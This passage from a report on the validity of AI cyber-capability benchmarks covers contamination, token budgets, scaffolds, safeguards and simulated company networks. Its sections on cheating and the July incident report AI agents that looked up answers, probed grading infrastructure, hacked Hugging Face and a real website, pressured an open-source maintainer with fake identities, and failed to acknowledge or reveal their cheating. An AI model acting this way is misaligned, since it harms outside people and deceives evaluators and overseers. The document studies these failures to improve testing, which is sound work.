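Astra beat Sol by 32 points at pass@1 in OpenAI's own test, on programs that neither model should have seen in training. Astra's lead on other tests is therefore unlikely to come only from memory. But SRE-Bench deliberately leaves out exploit development, so it can't show how much of Astra's score on ExploitBench came from memory. The pass@4 figures also slightly overstate the models' ability, because someone without the private grader couldn't tell which of the four answers is right.

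Using a privately written program was not enough to make a task hard. Spence and colleagues gave Sol and GPT-5.5 three compression programs, each compiled in the same eight ways. Both models solved all eight versions of a small private program of about 1,100 lines. They also solved all eight versions of a public compressor with about 200 altered lines, in around ten minutes and for less than $3 each. On the large private compressor, Sol solved seven versions and GPT-5.5 solved only three, at $24 to $31 per version.

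Spence and colleagues conclude that recognising public code can substitute for analysing it. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recognition. The large private compressor combines several altered compression methods with error correction and password protection, so it would probably be harder than the public one even for someone who had seen neither. The comparison also covers only one type of program and two models.

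Writing test programs privately prevents contamination only if the programs stay private afterward. SRE-Bench doesn't release its programs, so researchers who want a model tested must ask its developers to run it. Its paper also omits the solutions and discloses only program details that a weaker model proved able to work out. Irregular's confidential suites depend on similar secrecy.

SRE-Bench is vulnerable to contamination because models have to see the tasks to take the test. OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal evaluations involved 16,768 attempts, so the programs have presumably passed through the systems of two companies that train frontier models. The benchmark will stay uncontaminated only if those companies keep the records of these runs out of their training data. A leak from one program could also compromise others. For example, the game behaves identically in all four of its programming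 languages, so someone who learned its secrets from one version could use them on 64 of the 262 test programs.

Agents took shortcuts on the privately written programs too. In an early version of the benchmark, one agent found a hidden feature by reading its internal name in the compiled file. Other agents tried to clean up the imitation malware by deleting everything. Spence and colleagues looked for such tricks by having strong models attack the unfinished benchmark, and changed the programs or the grading whenever a trick worked.

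Their results also include a score that was too low, because some of Opus 5.5's failures came from misunderstanding the task. Adding one sentence that explained how the malware clean-up would be graded raised its pass@1 from 76.3% to 82.1%.

### Answers and shortcuts found during a run

CAISI searched its old test records with a language-model tool and had people confirm each successful case of cheating. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from past hacking contests, the tool found agents looking up published walkthroughs and submitting the flags they contained. CAISI had also mistakenly left a flag in a configuration file that agents could read. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, several models took a target server offline without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit, and the automatic grader accepted the result.

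Hamin and Edelman report that models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on the internal CVE-Bench. These are shares of all runs, so cheating can account for a larger share of a model's successes. If a model succeeded in 20% of its runs and 4.8% of all its runs were successes by cheating, almost a quarter of its successes would be invalid. Models tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded at it. CAISI found that every model tried to guess at least one flag on Cybench, and that none of the guesses were right.

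The models in that review are now well out of date, and some of the loopholes no longer exist. CVE-Bench's developers changed both the tasks and the infrastructure, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that the main fixes reduced agents' success rates.

Fixing a loophole and rerunning the test is better than deleting the suspicious successes. A study of ordinary programming shows how large the difference can be. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair real bugs that people have already fixed. The model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs.

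Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with normal access and 73.0% when Cursor reran the test with the projects' histories removed and most of the internet blocked. If Cursor had kept the first run and counted every retrieved answer as a failure, the score would have fallen to about 32%. But the rerun shows that the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer. Compared with the rerun, the original score was about 14 points too high, and 32% would have been about 41 points too low.

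The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when Cursor closed off the same sources, so the original set-up also exaggerated progress between the two models. The exact figures may not carry over to hacking, and Cursor has reason to prefer private benchmarks because it maintains one. But its own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the most of any model, which makes the study look less self-serving.

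Cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI gives models open internet access in some tests to learn what an attacker could do with them. An evaluator who does this has to check afterwards whether the model looked up answers, and has to stop it from harming anyone outside the test.

### How often models try to cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut or workaround that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and it counts attempts whether or not they worked. AISI gave models capture-the-flag tasks without prompting them to cheat, and used a language-model monitor to check each run's actions and visible reasoning. It refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and used cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed.

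In AISI's tests, all five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. GPT-5.4's rate represents 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many total runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate of cheating, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

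The rates don't measure how much cheating inflated any score. Many attempts fail, and AISI checks the records of runs by hand before it publishes capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results. An evaluator can't promise much more, since the check would miss a sufficiently well-hidden case.

Common methods of cheating included searching online for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually used an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

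Asking the models about their behaviour didn't work well. They often failed to acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and called them wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been honest misunderstanding, because models sometimes described the action accurately but considered it allowed.

The models' written reasoning was not much more helpful. The Decoder reports that Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cheating cases. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cases, because the model itself determines when to produce any. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. In some runs, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action.

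In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on the ExploitGym benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the benchmark's answers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

OpenAI later turned ExploitGym's hardest tasks into a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs according to *Path to Astra*, or 48.2% according to the launch announcement. Both figures are far above the 12.6% that AISI measured for Sol on AISI's own tasks. The definitions differ, but it is plausible that models cheat more on tasks they can't otherwise solve. If so, the newest and hardest benchmarks need the most checking.

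Astra made no such attempts. OpenAI cautions in the system card that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. The result is some evidence that Astra's scores are valid, but the runs behind them still need to be checked.

### Reading the record of a run

A log records what an agent received, what it did and how the grader judged the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a score without this record is weak evidence. Two agents can submit the same flag even though one broke into the target and the other copied the flag from a website.

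Logs also show that some scores are too low. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which missing tools, scoring bugs and refusals had been counted as a lack of ability. In their own study of a customer-service test, faulty and ambiguous tasks had reduced a measure of consistent success by nearly 50%. A cyber evaluator who checks only successful attempts for cheating would miss these errors.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even better benchmarks would still need log analysis, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. The CVE-Bench and SRE-Bench developers, for example, learned about loopholes by watching agents use them. Kirgis and colleagues accept that log analysis can also produce errors, especially when a language model reads the logs, but point out that reading existing logs costs far less than running more tests.

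How carefully evaluators must read the runs depends on the claim. A few confirmed examples are enough to show that models try to cheat, even if the monitor misses many others. Correcting a score is harder, because the evaluator needs to know how many cheating runs the monitor missed and how many honest ones it flagged. AISI's lower bounds support its claim that every tested model attempted to cheat, but they are not enough to adjust a benchmark result.

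Careful reading also takes time, which evaluators often don't have before a launch. AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside testers unable to verify their results properly. It cites the evaluation group METR, whose assessment of Sol was badly affected by cheating.

Logs show web searches, but they are much less useful for detecting contamination in training. A model that memorized an exploit may write it down without searching, and the log will look like the work of a skilled attacker. OpenAI could tell that Astra had recalled a vulnerability because it was the wrong one for the task. If Astra had recalled an exploit for the right vulnerability, the run might have looked legitimate.

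## How budget, tools and safeguards change a score

Contamination and cheating mostly raise scores, while small budgets, missing tools and refusals lower them. A score that is too low is arguably the more dangerous mistake when it is used to decide whether a model is safe to release. The best evidence on these effects comes from experiments that change one test condition and keep the model and tasks the same.

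### Token budgets

AISI and Irregular tested the effect of larger budgets. Each ran part of its private suite on frontier models released before and during November 2025, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, and solved some tasks for the first time.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from larger budgets. Newer models kept improving at the higher budgets, so their results at 50 million tokens may still understate what they can do.

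AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two figures, so the gain of 25 percentage points averages about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt.

A fixed token cap hides more of a newer model's ability than an older one's, because the older model gains little from extra tokens. Suppose that at 2 million tokens an older model scores 20% and a newer one 30%. If the older model has already levelled off and the newer one gains 5 points per doubling, the newer one reaches about 53% at 50 million tokens. The gap grows from 10 points to 33, so a test at the lower cap would miss most of the progress. AISI says many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of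 their situation, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks. Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview differed in the same way in ExploitGym's six-hour runs.

Not every model benefits from a higher token limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated different limits for two anonymous models. On InterCode, a set of fairly easy hacking puzzles, most of their successes took less than 2.5 million tokens, and raising the limit to 5 million added almost nothing. On the harder Cybench, extra tokens barely helped one of the models, which may have been using them on unproductive approaches. But AISI's late successes came between 10 million and 50 million tokens, so a lack of improvement up to 5 million doesn't rule out gains at higher limits.

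How much a larger budget helps also depends on the kind of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench rises with spending. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost, and agents that spent more didn't necessarily do better. AISI also cites results from METR suggesting that very large budgets may not help on every software engineering task.

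Testers can compare budgets without rerunning an agent. They run it once with a large budget, then count only the successes that came before a chosen cut-off. According to *Beyond Success Rate*, claims about budgets are most credible when they rest on this method, because the model, task and run are the same at every budget. However, an agent that knows it has few tokens may look for a quick route, so it could do better in a real run under a low cap than in the first part of a long run.

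Evaluators still use caps because, as AISI explains, they keep tests affordable and comparable. If a new model gets ten times its predecessor's budget, nobody can tell how much of its higher score comes from the extra tokens. Kirgis and colleagues point out that whether a cap makes a score wrong depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. A cap that stops an agent midway distorts a measurement of its general ability to attack, but it is just a test condition if the evaluator only claims to compare agents at that budget. An evaluator can serve both purposes by publishing the whole curve of score against budget and marking the usual cap on it.

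At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing is expensive because it takes many attempts. At that average, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 per model.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is very high when the budget is too small for the model to make real progress. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the point where the cost per success is lowest to choose a budget.

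That is a good way to estimate what attacks would cost, but the cheapest budget may not reveal the most ability. In AISI's example, if every attempt used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens under the 2-million cap and 167 million under the 50-million cap. An attacker with many possible targets would prefer the short attempts, while someone who had to break into one particular system might need the long ones.

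### Tools and scaffolds

Missing software packages can also lower a score. Transluce, which builds software for analysing records of agents' runs, found that GPT-4o was trying to use packages that the InterCode test machine didn't have. Installing them raised its score from 68.6% to 78%, a gain of 9.4 percentage points, or 14% in relative terms. Kirgis and colleagues write that adding missing tools often improves performance "by over 10%", which fits this case only as a relative gain.

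The test machine can also differ between versions of one benchmark. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* documents a version that adds packages commonly needed for the tasks, so two InterCode scores are comparable only if both testers used the same set-up.

Redesigning the agent can change scores much more. Petrov and Volkov (2025) collected several cases in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. On Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, the original testers reported 5% success on buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Google's Project Zero reached 100% after what Petrov and Volkov call "straightforward agent modifications". On InterCode, a 2023 paper reported success rates of up to 40%, and a later team reached 92% after five weeks of work on the agent.

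| Test | Change | Before | After | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode, with GPT-4o | Missing packages installed | 68.6% | 78% | 9.4 | 14% |
| InterCode, earlier paper against later one | New prompts and tools | 40% | 92% | 52 | 130% |
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | Agent modified | 5% | 100% | 95 | 1,900% |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption | Agent modified | 24% | 76% | 52 | 217% |

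The first row is the cleanest comparison because only the packages changed. Petrov and Volkov attribute both results in the second row to GPT-4o, but the 40% comes from a 2023 paper and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The earlier testers probably used an older model, so better elicitation may not account for the whole gain. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported the 92% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, where their headline result was 95%. They also allowed multiple attempts per task.

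These cases are also old, and developers now supply scaffolds made for their own models, so there may be less ability left to uncover. The choice of scaffold still matters, though. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 exploited one vulnerability to run arbitrary code when it used its own scaffold, and none when it used the plain one.

In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research tried to uncover hidden ability by offering AI teams $7,500 in prizes in a contest with 20 puzzles. They set the difficulty so that one of their own agents would solve about half of the puzzles. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19. One of those four had taken about 500 hours to develop and another 17 hours. A third was Claude Code, an off-the-shelf product, with a prompt for hacking puzzles.

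The puzzles were too easy to show whether the 500 hours had helped. In a second contest that month, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold to do. Someone who saw only the score of five could easily have blamed the model. The two agents may have used different models, so the contest doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, but Palisade attributed its poor result to its scaffold.

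Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) cautions that its tests may underestimate what the coding model CWM could do with better tools, because Meta gave it only two basic ones, for running Bash and Python commands. CWM solved ten of Cybench's 40 tasks at pass@10, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. Meta chose that limit because successful attempts usually finished well before it. The limit is reasonable for the models Meta tested, but it could badly understate the ability of a model that keeps making progress for hours.

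Meta concluded that CWM was no more dangerous than other open models. It tested three of those models in the same way, and they solved 7, 10 and 11 of the Cybench tasks. Weak tools distort a comparison less than they distort an absolute score, if they hold back every model about equally.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested four standard scaffolds on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by up to 26.7 percentage points and changed the ranking of the models.

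Zhang and colleagues also examined a data-collection benchmark in which the scaffold handled most of the task, including retrying failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader checked the form of the answer, not whether the data was right. To separate the models' scores, Zhang and colleagues had to both leave the work to the models and grade the data itself. Eight models then scored from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

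They conclude that a score measures a model's ability only if the model makes the decisions that the test is supposed to measure. If the scaffold makes them, the score measures the whole system. Their experiments didn't involve hacking, but the same reasoning applies to one of Meta's tests, in which agents attacked ten practice machines. Meta told the agents what types of vulnerability were present and which steps to complete, and whenever an agent failed a step, Meta supplied the correct result so that the agent could continue. The four models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average, and none of them fully compromised a machine. Because Meta supplied the plan, these results are evidence only of how well the models can carry one out.

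Giving every model the same scaffold may still put some at a disadvantage. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that developers' training can make models perform worse in open-source scaffolds. A shared scaffold is better for isolating the effect of changing the model, but estimating what a capable attacker could achieve requires the best scaffold the tester can find for each model.

### Why Claude Opus 4.7 scored below its predecessor

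On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited the intended flaw in seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Wang and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging that the flaw was impossible to exploit. They attribute its lower score to this, rather than to weaker ability or to Anthropic training it to refuse.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
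| Exploited the intended flaw | 15 | 7 |
| Captured any flag | 36 | 9 |
| Average length of a run | 66.7 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| Average calls to the model per run | 286 | 54 |
| Average calls in successful runs | 102 | 102 |
| Average cost of a run | $21.76 | $3.40 |

Chance alone could explain the gap between 15 and seven, since two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about one time in seven. But chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 36 captured flags and nine.

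The successful runs took about the same number of calls for both models, so the difference came mostly from how long each model kept trying when it hadn't found an exploit. Wang and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort but used a lower setting for Opus 4.7 because that model stopped early.

Opus 4.7 was also cheaper to run because it gave up early. Going by the average costs, the whole benchmark cost about $3,100 for Opus 4.7 and $19,500 for Opus 4.6, or roughly $440 and $1,300 per success. A fixed budget might have bought more exploits from Opus 4.7, despite its lower score, as long as repeated attempts kept producing new ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, because they made only one attempt per task. Their results also don't show how much better Opus 4.7 would have done if the scaffold had pushed it to continue.

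Models may also underperform deliberately without anyone detecting it, which weakens a low score as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### Refusals, filters and what the public can obtain

Developers of closed models usually train them to decline some requests and run separate filters that can block a conversation. Both safeguards can lower a score. OpenAI and Anthropic switch off the filters for approved security researchers, but this doesn't undo the training. In ExploitGym's main runs, which used this kind of access, GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of the 898 tasks, or 4%. GLM-5.1 refused 23. Wang and colleagues report no refusals by Opus 4.7.

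Graders normally count a refusal as a failure, and some refusals are hard to spot. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b, one of the models it compared with CWM, sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a puzzle without trying to solve it. This may help explain why gpt-oss-120b solved none of Cybench's hard tasks. If so, the comparison overstated how dangerous CWM was relative to gpt-oss-120b, which is an error on the side of caution.

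Filters can have a much larger effect. GPT-5.5 exploited the intended flaw in 120 ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned on the default filters and used the ordinary prompt, it produced no exploits. The filters blocked the agent before it had used any tools in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, it made 4.4 valid requests on average and never got past gathering information about the target.

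Both results are valid. The 120 successes are the better measure of the model's ability, while the zero is what a member of the public would have got by asking directly. A determined user might get more by looking for ways around the filters. To estimate how much more, evaluators have to run a separate test in which they attack the safeguards.

The right configuration therefore depends on who the evaluator is worried about.

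| User | Closest test condition |
|---|---|
| Member of the public using a closed model | Safeguards on, with attempts to get around them |
| Approved security researcher | Filters off, trained refusals still in place |
| Someone who steals a closed model | Filters off, with a strong scaffold, a large budget and retraining |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | The same as for a stolen model |

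The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run it without the developer's filters. This complicates comparisons with closed models. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with leading US models, they switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which was the right choice for comparing ability. With those safeguards on, the gap would probably have been smaller, and it would have been closer to the difference in what ordinary users could get from each model.

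### Retraining an open-weight model

Anyone with a model's weights can also fine-tune it, or train it further on material of their choice. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals a model was trained to give or add skills, so a test of the model as released may understate what people will be able to do with it. Academic researchers have raised smaller open-weight models' scores on hacking puzzles by up to about ten percentage points by fine-tuning them on only a few hundred recorded solutions.

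According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of the Kimi K3.1 Pro version it released in October 2026. The company reported scores for this version and for one trained with that material, both on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
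|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, doubling the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still kept five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training across hundreds of fields. Better general programming probably also made the model better at exploiting software, and removing material about attacks wouldn't prevent that. Because the model started from Kimi K3, it may also have kept Kimi K3's knowledge of hacking.

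The 81% score measures what users get from the model as released. The 90.5% is a better guide to what a skilled group could get by putting similar material back, but it isn't a firm upper limit, because a group that cared only about hacking might train the model further than Moonshot did. Few people have the computing power and expertise to retrain a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, but one group could do it and share the result with everyone else.

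Meta didn't test malicious fine-tuning before releasing CWM, though it plans to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations. Meta assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. That assumption seems weak for the same reason, and CWM has only 32 billion parameters, so retraining it would be far cheaper.

Moonshot's percentages shouldn't be compared with scores from other benchmarks. Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test but ran arbitrary code on none of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities when the UK and US institutes tested it, so Moonshot's test is probably easier or more generous in its scoring. Comparing models within Moonshot's test is more informative. The cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can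 do, but it also means the cuts did little to limit attackers who could use DeepSeek's model instead.

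## Attacks on simulated company networks

Most of the tests described so far give an agent a single program to attack. Someone breaking into a company also has to find out which machines are on the network, steal login details, move from one machine to the next and reach something worth taking. A cyber range tests whether an agent can do all of this in sequence. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had completed one of its ranges for the first time, in three of ten attempts. By December, a newer model had completed a much harder range in all 12 attempts.

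### Steps and completed attacks

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, has around 20 machines across four sections, according to The Decoder. The agent starts inside the network without any login details and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

An agent can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, twice the limit in AISI's longest tests of single tasks. That is more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold condenses earlier parts of the run as it goes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses some of AISI's data, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores a run by how many it reaches.

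Evaluators can report how often an agent completes the whole attack, or how many steps it completes on average. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives both. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

Mythos Preview's runs were uneven, which the average doesn't show. Its three complete runs account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. In those seven, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually did, so most of its lead came from the three complete runs. A model that reached step 22 every time would have had the same average without ever getting the data.

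Completion better measures whether an attacker would reach the goal. Step counts, like partial credit on ExploitBench, are more useful while no model can finish. They also capture some real danger, since an intruder who has stolen passwords can do damage without reaching the database.

In long attacks, small gains in reliability at each step also produce large gains in the completion rate. Suppose an agent had the same chance of getting past each of the 32 steps and couldn't retry. With a 96.3% chance per step, it would complete the range 30% of the time, and with a 98.4% chance, 60% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry many of them, but a doubled completion rate needn't reflect a dramatic change in skill.

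### A newer checkpoint and three figures for GPT-5.5

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, is the seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and couldn't complete the attack. AISI therefore cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

On 13 May 2026, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI pointed out that a later version of a model can change estimates of what frontier models can do, even without a new release. Two accurate reports about "Mythos Preview" could therefore give completion rates of 30% and 60% on The Last Ones, depending on the checkpoint.

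GPT-5.5 has three different scores on The Last Ones. OpenAI's system card gives one completion in ten, from testing before the launch. AISI's first report on the model gives two in ten, and its May post gives three in ten. The chart in that post labels the model GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Decoder, although AISI's text calls it GPT-5.5. AISI's two scores may therefore be for different models, with the May score belonging to the version for security work.

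Some runs may appear in more than one of the three totals, so adding the totals could count those runs more than once. If the totals came from separate runs of equally capable versions, adding them would give a better estimate, six completions in 30.

### What ten runs can distinguish

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, meaning how often it would succeed over unlimited attempts. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with each result. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works fairly well for small samples.

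| Model | Range | Completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AISI's first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

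The difference between two and three completions is almost no evidence of a difference in ability. If a model's true success rate were 25%, two sets of ten runs would give different totals about four times in five. Chance is enough to explain GPT-5.5's rise from two to three, though the version may have changed too.

The difference between three and six completed runs is stronger evidence, but still weak. If both Mythos Preview checkpoints had a true completion rate of 45%, their totals would differ by at least three about one time in four. By a common statistical standard (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level), a model would have to complete nine of ten runs to be clearly better than one that completed three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each model. At the full budget, those runs would use more than eight billion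 tokens in total.

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. The results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence for that. The first completions of Cooling Tower strengthen the case, because results on both ranges changed in the same direction. But if the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, three successes after none would not be decisive, because a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 28%. A real improvement seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

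Average step counts capture more information from each run, but some of AISI's averages are based on even fewer runs. AISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each up to the full 100 million tokens, but it ran four older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, only five times each beyond 10 million.

Each range is also only a single network, a problem that more runs would not fix. The confidence intervals cover repeated attacks on The Last Ones, but not attacks on other companies' networks, where a model might do much better or worse. Partly for this reason, AISI didn't use its two ranges when it estimated how fast AI hacking ability was growing.

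### One success in sixteen

OpenAI tests models on separate scenarios in its own ranges and counts a scenario as passed if the model completes it at least once in 16 trials. If trials are independent, models with quite different levels of reliability can get nearly the same result under this rule.

| True completion rate | Chance of passing under OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| 4% | 48% |
| 10% | 81% |
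| 20% | 97% |
| 30% | 99.7% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% |

A model with a true success rate of 30% and one with a rate of 60% would both almost certainly pass, so OpenAI's rule would miss an improvement that AISI's measure might pick up. But OpenAI's method is better at finding rare successes. A model that completes an attack 4% of the time has about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once in AISI's 10 runs and nearly an even chance in OpenAI's 16.

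The two scores also measure different things. OpenAI's is the share of scenarios that a model can complete at all, while AISI's is how often a model completes one particular attack. The same model could score 80% on OpenAI's measure and 30% on AISI's. AISI's score is more relevant to an intruder who may get only one try, but scores from AISI's early ranges are still optimistic because those ranges don't penalise an agent for actions that would set off security alerts.

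### The July incident and internet access

AISI used to give agents in its ranges open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI found that agents trying to solve a range had acted against real people and organisations, and it disclosed the incident in August. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

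AISI had allowed the agents to access the internet, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

The evaluation compared an existing range with a new one over 122 runs of seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

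The runs weren't independent, so those rates don't cleanly compare the two models. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. OpenAI reports that Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

This also makes ability harder to measure. A confidence interval calculated from ten runs assumes that each run is a fresh attempt. If one agent leaves something useful online for the next, the ten runs contain less information than ten fresh attempts would, and the later ones may look better than they should. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a similar effect in its tests, where one model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target. AISI hasn't reported that this affected its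 spring results, but it said in its incident report that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Some of the July runs also had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the range without going beyond the intended task. Failure in such a run is weak evidence that the agent lacks the skill. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may make models more likely to break rules, although some agents broke rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

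In a separate incident around the same time, Irregular meant to isolate a set of hacking puzzles from the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reassessed its test design, and it was able to resume most of its work. Evaluators must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

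These changes make the tests safer but make new scores harder to compare with old ones. An agent that can't freely download tools or read documentation has a harder task, so a model tested in November could score lower than an equally capable one tested in April. The November model also has a harder time looking up answers, which makes its successes more convincing. Live monitoring can block an action partway through a run, and evaluators then have to decide whether to count the run as a failure or leave it out.

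AISI could estimate the overall effect by rerunning a model from the spring on The Last Ones under the new controls. But with ten runs, it would probably detect only a very large difference.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones imitates a small company with weak defences, and its designers planted a route through the network. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted route, to find out whether models could also break into that.

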